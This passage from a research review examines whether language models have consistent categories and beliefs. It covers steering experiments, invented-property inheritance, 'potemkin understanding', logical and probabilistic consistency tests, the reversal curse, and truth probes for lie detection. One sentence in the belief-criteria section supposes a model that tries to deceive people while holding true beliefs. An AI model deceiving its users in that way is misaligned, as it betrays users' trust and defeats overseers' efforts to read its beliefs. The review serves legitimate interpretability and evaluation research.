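Steering provides better evidence that a model uses its categories. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, learned mathematical maps from the activation for an item to that for its parent category, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". They trained a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They also steered the models. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France".

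Across four models and five subject areas, the maps found the right parent in 53 to 98 per cent of cases, while steering succeeded in 12 to 75 per cent. For example, when Qwen3 14B was tested on organisms, the maps found the right parent in 80 per cent of cases, but steering worked in only 12 per cent. A model may not use a category that can be read from its representations, or it may use the category in a form that this kind of edit cannot change.

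Some of the readings also place an item in a category that doesn't fall within the category chosen at the next level up. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method placed the dolphin in Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, and then in fish at the next level up. It placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India and then in Eastern Asia. This may happen because the method picks the best match at each level without checking it against the level below, so a dolphin's resemblance to fish can affect one level and not another. Sakata and colleagues tested only relations that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the mistakes may come from the maps rather than the model.

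The steering test checks only the category it changes. A stricter test would also check the broader category that contains it. If an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia. A model that still placed it in Europe would have conflicting representations of where Paris is.

### Passing properties down

Researchers often test inheritance with invented properties, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and half matched it with something outside it. The models were right 79 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

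Similarity affected the answers too. The models' probability of answering yes had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with similarity. But they didn't rely on similarity alone. On average they extended properties even to dissimilar members of a category, and only Llama 3 8B also tended to extend them to similar things outside it. A system that relied on similarity alone would extend the properties of birds to bees before penguins, because by one measure, taken from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

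Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for the part of the activations that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied this part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. At the best location in each model, it did so 80 to 85 per cent of the time on a balanced set of pairs, but only 63 to 67 per cent of the time when the pairs were limited to members unlike their category and non-members that resembled it. The part of the activations that seemed to represent category membership was also sensitive to similarity.

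In experiments that Steven Sloman published in 1998, people were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Whether this is inconsistent depends on what "birds are daxable" means. If it means that every bird is daxable, someone who is certain that penguins are birds should be equally sure about both. If it is a generalisation like "birds fly", it makes sense to be less sure about penguins, since unusual members are the most likely to be exceptions. The prompts in the model experiment allow either reading. A clearer test would repeat the questions with "every bird is daxable". If a model was sure that robins and penguins are both birds but was still more confident about one than the other, that would be a real inconsistency.

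Another disadvantage of real words is that nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contains about them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) therefore invented eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and mixed sentences about them into the training data of several small models. The sentences never stated the categories, so the models could only infer which entities belonged together from the properties they shared.

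One entity also had an extra property $P$, and the question was whether the models would extend it to that entity's closest relative, $E$. Let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be properties that the training text gave to entities in other categories. The measure was

$$\log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(C_i \mid E),$$

averaged over several wordings. It is positive if the model extends $P$ to $E$ more readily than it extends the other properties. It was positive in the main experiments, and the difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. In one model, they could reconstruct the whole tree of categories from the activations, which was impossible before this training.

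Larger models generally showed a weaker effect for the same amount of training data. The suggested explanation is that they memorise individual facts faster and so have less need to group the entities. If so, a model can be better at recalling facts while relying less on categories. The invented tree had no exceptions, so the experiment does not test how models handle cases like penguins. The measure is also unsuitable for testing whether categories survive rewording, because it averages over wordings, and a positive average can include some that gave the opposite result.

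### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each relevant text 1 if the interpretation counts it as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having $f^*$. For a haiku, a definition is usually enough, because someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its own interpretation $f$ differs from $f^*$.

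"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they gave a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time on each of two other tasks, writing an example and editing one. They also got just over a quarter of their answers wrong when classifying examples, an error score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

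A model might make these mistakes because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether that text was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the proportion of cases in which the model's answer didn't match what it had been asked to produce, so a model that guesses would again score 1.

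| Model | Incoherence | Classification errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with each other in about a third of cases. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was only 2 per cent, although it made nearly as many classification errors. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as incorrect ones. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than the other five models, whose concepts may in some cases be consistent but wrong. Those five may also have seemed consistent because the examples they produced were easy to recognise. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to use the label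 "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It could do this with perfect consistency, which is one reason it matters whose categories the evaluator takes as the standard.

The incoherence score also mixes the ability to classify text with the ability to write it. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a line that rhymed, and then recognised that the line didn't rhyme. Its explanation and final verdict agree, so it could have failed only at the writing. A person can also know what a sonnet is without being able to write one, though few people would fail at such a simple rhyme. Asking a model to classify the same text twice, with the question worded differently, would test its categories more directly.

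In a second, automated test, the model writes a question related to one it has already answered correctly, answers it, and then grades its own answer. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. The disagreement shows that something went wrong, but not which of the two responses reflects the model's concept of a third cousin.

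These tests examine only the models' answers, so they cannot establish that the activations contain conflicting representations. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newer ones, had an incoherence score of 0.03, so GPT-4o's score of 0.64 is a poor guide to current systems.

### When the verdict should change

The studies of activations mostly leave out the most difficult categories. Nava and Wyart excluded words with more than one sense among the candidates, and Sakata and colleagues gave every item a single parent. Outside these experiments, words are ambiguous and many categories have vague boundaries, so a model that always gave the same answer would often be wrong.

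A model should put "bat" in different categories in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball, because the word means different things. Translation can also change the categories. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, so a model can put two shades in one category in English and in two categories in Russian without contradicting itself. In both cases the question has changed. To test for this, the evaluator can keep the two contexts but write the intended meaning into the prompt, for example by asking whether a bat, "meaning the animal", is a mammal. If the answers now agree, the earlier difference was probably sensitivity to context, but if they still differ, the model is inconsistent.

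The standard for a vague word such as "tall" depends on context. A man who is 185 centimetres tall is tall for a jockey but not for a professional basketball player. An evaluator could ask the model about heights from 160 to 210 centimetres, in steps of five, for both professions. The cutoff should differ between the professions, but within each one, anyone taller than a person the model calls tall should also count as tall. A model that calls a basketball player of 200 centimetres tall and one of 205 centimetres not tall has made a mistake wherever the cutoff is.

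Near the cutoff, the answers may vary even when the context doesn't, because programs usually pick tokens partly at random. An even split between yes and no is reasonable for a borderline height. The evaluator should repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary by chance. A change of context matters only if it shifts the answers by more than that.

Other categories have no single feature that all their members share. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games, which he compared to members of a family who resemble each other in different ways. Chess has a winner and patience has only one player, while ring-a-ring o' roses has neither a winner nor a score. Any short definition of "game" will conflict with some sensible verdict, so a test that compares definitions with verdicts would mark a competent speaker as inconsistent. This could affect some of the potemkin results. A Shakespearean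 sonnet has strict rules, but one of the models' tasks was to judge whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, which can be a matter of degree.

Context can also change which resemblances are relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bears and whales are likely to share biological properties, such as having a certain artery, while tigers and eagles may share a way of hunting. Grouping the animals differently for these two purposes is consistent. To test a category like "game", an evaluator should change a relevant feature and an irrelevant one separately. For example, a child bouncing a ball against a wall is doing something more like a game if she keeps score, but changing the ball from blue to red makes no difference.

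Sobotka and colleagues trained two models to treat one invented entity as closest to a second, then gave them prompts that grouped it with a third. As the examples accumulated, the models came to extend the first entity's properties more readily to the third than to the second. This gradual change of category looks like a response to the evidence in the prompt rather than noise. But a misleading prompt could override a correct category in the same way, so an evaluator should also vary the quality of the evidence. If a user defines "fish" as anything that lives in water, the model should agree that dolphins are fish in that sense, but it should not agree just because the user keeps insisting that they are.

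## Whether the relations a model infers agree with each other

Suppose a model answers that a cup is to the left of a plate, but denies that the plate is to the right of the cup. These answers conflict, because each claim follows from the other. Several relations can bind one answer to another in this way:

| Relation | Example | Answers that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" | Yes to both, or no to both |
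| Conjunction | "Omar sings and dances" and "Omar sings" | Yes, then no |
| Entailment | "The animal is a whale" and "The animal is a mammal" | Yes, then no |
| Converse | "The cup is left of the plate" and "The plate is right of the cup" | Yes to one and no to the other |
| Transitivity | "Jane is older than Martha", "Martha is older than Karen" and "Jane is older than Karen" | Yes, yes, then no |
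| Equivalence under rewording | "Ada wrote the letter" and "The letter's author is Ada" | Yes to one and no to the other |

When a model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, evaluators can check them against the axioms of probability. They don't need to know the correct answers to test either kind of response. For example, nobody knows how many stars there are, but if a model says yes to both "Is the number odd?" and "Is the number even?", one answer must be wrong. Evaluators can also test forecasts this way before the outcomes are known. However, a model can pass by being consistently wrong or by giving uninformative answers, such as a probability of one half for both questions about the stars.

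### Rewording a question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used templates to write 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the original question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Other versions add negations or change the sentence to the passive voice.

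Without worked examples or extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 86.6 per cent of families. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, also scored 98.9 per cent on the original questions but got all five versions right in only 60.3 per cent of families. A model that made independent errors on 1.1 per cent of all questions would get all five right in about 95 per cent of families, since $0.989^5 \approx 0.95$. Both models scored lower than that, so the reworded questions must have been harder.

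GPT-5.4 got 86 per cent of families right in propositional logic, which covers words such as "and", "or" and "if". It got 84 per cent right on conditional fallacies, such as inferring rain from wet ground. Its worst category was nested negation, at 50 per cent. A typical question is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The right answer is yes, because the negations cancel out. But in ordinary English, people often use "Is it not the case that...?" to invite agreement with whatever comes next. Someone who is sure that cats are mammals would answer no if they heard the question that way.

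This scoring uses an answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to all five versions would count as inconsistent. That makes little difference when a model gets nearly all the original questions right.

### A claim and its negation

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoided leading questions by using the wording "Is it true that the label is not X?" The study used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, the researchers asked for the probability that it applied and the probability that it didn't, which gave 480 pairs that should each add up to 1.

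The average distance from 1 was 0.064 for Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, it was 0.293 when Li and colleagues measured how likely the model's first word was to be "yes" rather than "no", and 0.122 when they asked the model to write down its probabilities.

The two methods also gave opposite impressions of Qwen. Its first-word probabilities for a statement and its negation were usually too low, adding up to about 0.74 on average rather than 1, and they favoured "no" for both in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its written probabilities were slightly too high, adding up to about 1.05. An evaluator who had used only one of these methods would have attributed an effect of the method to the model.

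Negation is also an easier test than some others. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. Jev's slight tendency to say yes counts three times in that total but only once in a negation pair.

In a related test, reported in *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave four small models 204 sets of premises and asked, in separate queries, whether the premises entailed a conclusion and whether they entailed its negation. Consistent premises can't entail both, so a model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two queries should not add up to more than 1. They can add up to less, because the premises may entail neither. For example, "Some guests are vegetarian" entails neither that Omar, one of the guests, is vegetarian nor that he isn't.

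Qwen2.5-3B exceeded 1 by only 0.025 on average, but it committed to an answer on just 7.4 per cent of the items. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4 per cent and exceeded 1 on every item. Mohammad and Hasan call Qwen's consistency vacuous. This is a little hasty, because the premises of some items leave the matter open, and "no" to both questions is then the right response. But that response would be right for 92.6 per cent of the items only if very few had a definite answer. The same problem can arise with probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all of their tests without reading the items if it gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3.

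### Larger sets of probabilities

Forecasts about the same event can conflict even when each looks reasonable. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers, a strategy called a Dutch book.

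In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who bought one-dollar bets on the small fall and the small rise, and sold one on the combined range, would gain 3.3 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar of bets. That rate, about 0.011, is also the largest change someone would have to make to any of the three probabilities if they made them consistent by changing them as little as possible.

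The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the difference in coherence.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One remark was that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, and another was that the user felt optimistic about the stock. Optimism might be weak evidence that the price will rise, but even then the model should have changed all its probabilities together so that they stayed consistent with each other.

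*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) introduces a test called CoherenceBench, which includes questions that take two steps to answer, such as the nationality of a film's director. Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on each of these questions with its confidence on a version that supplied the answer to the first step, in this example the director's name. The second version should be easier, but the main model they tested was less confident on it 31 per cent of the time.

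Some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the director being Anna or Berta, a probability of 1 to Anna being French, and a probability of 0.5 to Berta being French. It should then assign a probability of 0.75 to the director being French. If it is told that the director was Berta, that probability should fall to 0.5. The extra information lowers the model's confidence without violating the probability axioms.

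Chance could also explain part of the 31 per cent figure. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. If a model gave its most common answer 75 per cent of the time to both versions, the count would still be lower on the easier version in about 42 per cent of comparisons. Matta and colleagues describe many of the drops as substantial, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole figure. But the figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the model's credences break the axioms.

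Larger models don't reliably do better on such tests. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that consistency on transitivity and entailment often fell as models grew, across three model families. According to the paper, this doesn't make the larger models worse at reasoning overall, since they may spread their probabilities differently over related predictions.

### The reversal curse

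Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known failure with converses in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when asked who composed the work, but gave the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when asked about the name. When the training sentences put the name first, the model had the opposite problem. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

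A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal personal information. But Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap.

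A missing answer is different from a contradiction. A model that knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, but says it doesn't know who her son is, has failed to draw a conclusion. It would contradict itself only if it gave an incompatible answer, such as that she had no son. Evaluators also have to check that the reversed question is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always produce a true converse. "A robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin.

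Berglund and colleagues found that models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was not that they misunderstood converses. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the problem partly to the training objective. A model that learns to predict the next word from "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of..." practises getting from the name to the music, but never the reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that exposure to both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

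*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that training a model to fill in hidden words at either end of a fact doesn't give it one fact that it can use both ways. After this training, BERT answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, and a version of Gemma answered 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero if the models never had to predict the name during training. The activations for a fact and its converse also remained far apart, as if each model had stored two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple connections between the two, so a more complicated one may exist. But if the entries are separate, correcting one might leave the other unchanged, and the model would then contradict itself.

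### Explaining an inconsistent pair

When a model gives two conflicting answers, it may represent the matter in two incompatible ways, it may have a consistent representation that it fails to use, or it may have misread one of the questions. The conflict may also be due to chance.

Chance is the easiest of these to check, because the evaluator can repeat each question. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions in Andrews and Sarkar's test, so chance explained little of its incoherence. Li and colleagues repeated every question to Jev and estimated that random variation alone would put its pairs 0.013 away from 1, but they were actually 0.064 away. Making a model always pick its most probable token, as Gu and Chen did where they could, removes the randomness but can hide a near tie. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51, a trivial change in wording might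 change the answer to "no".

To detect a misreading, an evaluator needs to change the wording of a question without changing its logic. When Gu and Chen put questions into the passive voice, GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the new version right 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for contrapositives, so its problem was not with rewording in general. Li and colleagues had no ordinary paraphrases, but they described the same outcome as "not X" and as "Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its error on negation, so some of the negation error may be sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also tested whether double negatives were confusing Qwen by removing labels that already had a negative meaning, such as "contradiction". Qwen's average error on first-word probabilities rose from 0.293 to 0.385, so double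 negatives were not the main problem.

If a model has the relevant information but fails to use it, supplying that information should help, as it does when a model can reverse a fact stated in its prompt but not one learned in training. Asking related questions together can help for the same reason. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 forecasts in one query, almost all of the incoherence disappeared. The model may have adjusted the numbers until they added up, rather than deriving them from one underlying forecast. Combining questions made no difference to Jev, whose average error on negation stayed at 0.064.

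If the answers still disagree after all these checks, a conflict in what the model represents becomes more likely. Matta and colleagues similarly propose attributing incoherence to the model's beliefs when a measure of confidence is stable under rewording but still breaks the axioms. By that rule, however, their 31 per cent figure does not show incoherent beliefs, because the confidence measure behind it changed by an average of 0.163 when they paraphrased the question. Even a stable measure would support that conclusion only by ruling out other explanations.

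### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gu and Chen found that setting this reasoning to high raised the share of families that GPT-5.4 got right from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negation, from 84 to 98 per cent on conditional fallacies, and from 86 to 100 per cent on propositional logic. These improvements suggest that most of the earlier failures came from how the model processed the questions rather than from conflicting beliefs about cats or rain.

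But the same setting reduced its score on quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", from 92 to 20 per cent. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, which was wrong every time according to the answer key. It may have been too cautious, or it may have been using a different logic. In modern logic, "all the students passed" is true if there are no students, so it doesn't imply that some students passed. If the questions relied on inferences like this, some of the model's answers could be defended. But that would not explain all of them, because the model gave this answer to 24 of the 50 original questions and to 38 of the 50 versions with a double negation, so its verdict changed with the wording in at least 14 families.

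GPT-5.4's overall score was 86.6 per cent both with and without reasoning, because the gains and losses cancelled out. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, reached 96.9 per cent, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Asking for step-by-step thinking in the prompt helped much less. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score only from 60.3 to 61.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reasoning also has an uneven effect on probabilities. When Matta and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its average error on conjunctions fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but its sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed. Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how often past returns fell in each range and then adjust the result using its judgment. This made its forecasts less coherent, but giving it the finished counts made them more coherent. Perhaps the model adjusted the counts differently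 for each question.

A model's written reasoning could help explain an inconsistency. If the model notes a contradiction in its reasoning but ignores it in the answer, it has failed to use something it had worked out. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves how often this happens as a question for future work. A case where the reasoning doesn't mention the contradiction would be harder to interpret, because written reasoning may leave out part of the processing that led to the answer.

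## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

Since a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, researchers have also tried to use its activations to identify which claims it treats as true. They are looking for a belief-like representation, an internal state that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. If they found one, they could check whether the model's beliefs agree with each other even when its answers don't. But a probe returns a number whether or not the model has such a representation, so researchers first need to decide what would count as finding one.

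### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

Accuracy means that the representation mostly marks true claims as true and false claims as false, at least on subjects where the model should know the answers. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does well. If it gave good travel advice while its supposed beliefs about cities were mostly wrong, something else would have to explain the advice. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, because a model trained on falsehoods could reasonably believe them. They decided against this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after being trained on most of the good text on the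 internet.

They define coherence as a combination of consistency and richness. Consistency means that the beliefs are at least nearly logically consistent, or that the credences roughly obey the axioms of probability. It also means that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. Richness means that the representation also covers logical combinations of sentences. If a probe can read a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two sentences joined by "and".

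One reason to require coherence is that standard theories of rational belief require it. Another is that a good measurement shouldn't depend on trivial details, such as the order of the two halves of an "and" sentence. A third is that if a representation were very incoherent, there would be no clear answer to what the model believes. The second reason applies to the probe as much as to the model, so an incoherent result could come from either.

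Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works on every subject. If a probe works equally well for cities, numbers and plants, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions they cannot answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that kept track of the truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no systematic way to find them. There is weak evidence that this happens. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones could differ between statements such as "Paris is in France" and their negations.

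Use means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then edits the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to move it from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammatical number, because what someone does with a belief also depends on what they want. A model trying to deceive people would also benefit from true beliefs, but its output would be very different from an honest model's.

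### Probes that failed on negated sentences

Researchers who built early probes for truth aimed mainly at accuracy. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, and then added negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

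Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been more accurate. A probe that tracked truth should have scored about 82 per cent on both kinds of statement. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated ones, because negation reverses the correct answer. The results for negated statements lie between these two figures, so the probes were responding to something that negation only partly reversed.

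Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the ordinary statements, including the scientific ones, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific statements correctly.

More varied training data would probably help, but researchers can only use statements that they can label with confidence, which rules out most of philosophy, much of economics and anything about the future. Nearly all the remaining true statements are also widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do just as well in the tests. It might even do better if some labels were wrong. For example, one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements was that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

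Even an accurate probe might not measure the model's own credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle doesn't believe them. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that the model never uses.

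### A probe that learns only from consistency

In 2022, Burns and colleagues avoided labels altogether by training a probe to be consistent. They gave a model pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Write $x^+$ for the first statement, $x^-$ for its negation, and $p$ for the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

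$$\bigl(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could get this sum by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the outputs is close to 0. The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Take the pair "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind", and suppose that most people believe bats are blind, although they aren't. Here is how four different probes would do:

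| What the probe detects | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether most people believe it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it lacks the word "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Falsehood is one such property, so a probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true can also reach zero loss.

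Levinstein and Herrmann extend the argument to properties such as being both true and widely believed. They point out that the probability that a claim has such a property and the probability that it lacks it must add up to 1. This is correct, but it doesn't quite show that a probe for the property would have a low loss. Suppose bats can see but few people believe it. Then neither "Bats can see" nor "Bats cannot see" is both true and widely believed, so the probe would return 0 for both and its loss would be 1. To avoid this, the probe would have to detect one property in ordinary sentences and another in negated ones. The problem doesn't arise if all the truths in the training data are widely believed, because a probe for truth and a probe for this property would then give the same outputs.

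A stricter test of coherence can show that a probe has not found beliefs, because it rules out some other properties the probe might have found. Suppose one person believes both $A$ and $B$, a second believes only $A$, and a third believes only $B$. Most of them believe $A$ and most believe $B$, but only one believes "$A$ and $B$", so "most people believe this" fails a test that includes conjunctions. Other properties would pass every logical test, so coherence cannot show that a probe has found beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, who note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, give the example of being true in some other possible world. If that world is one where Paris is in Italy, its truths are just as consistent with each other as the real ones.

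Results varied between experiments. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80 per cent, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested that was built like today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple facts about science and companies, they easily got a low loss, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. Accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent, because the verdicts of a probe that is usually wrong can be reversed. In the last layer, the probe's outputs averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

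Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activation of each group, with and without "not", and rescaling the rest. This removes the difference in averages that a linear probe would need to tell the groups apart. But the LLaMA figures came from a probe that was a small neural network, which can also detect differences in how the activations are spread around the average.

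The loss also makes the probe's output a poor guide to credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is unsure.

### More capable models and longer sentences

The failures on negation may have been partly due to the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. For each topic, they computed the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were unrelated to truth.

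The probes scored above 0.5 on none of the six topics for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 3.1 8B, on five for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for the version of that model trained to follow instructions. For the better models, the type of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier inconsistency came from the language model rather than the probes. The pattern across models supports this, but a score of 0.51 would have counted as a success, so the number of successful topics is a poor measure of how consistent the better models are.

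They also tested whether the probes could learn to separate true statements from false ones without relying on anything the model had learned. They replaced Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The information about truth therefore came from the model's training.

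Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or", which comes closer to testing richness. All the probes scored above 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, but they could have done so without distinguishing "and" from "or". A probe that only counted how many of the two parts are true would rank every true "and" sentence above every false one, because true ones have two true parts and false ones have fewer. It would also rank "or" sentences perfectly, because true ones have at least one true part and false ones have none. Yet it would give the same score to "Paris is in France and Lyon is in Italy", which is false, and "Paris is in France or Lyon is in Italy", which is true. A better test would mix the two kinds of sentence and use a single cutoff between true and false for both.

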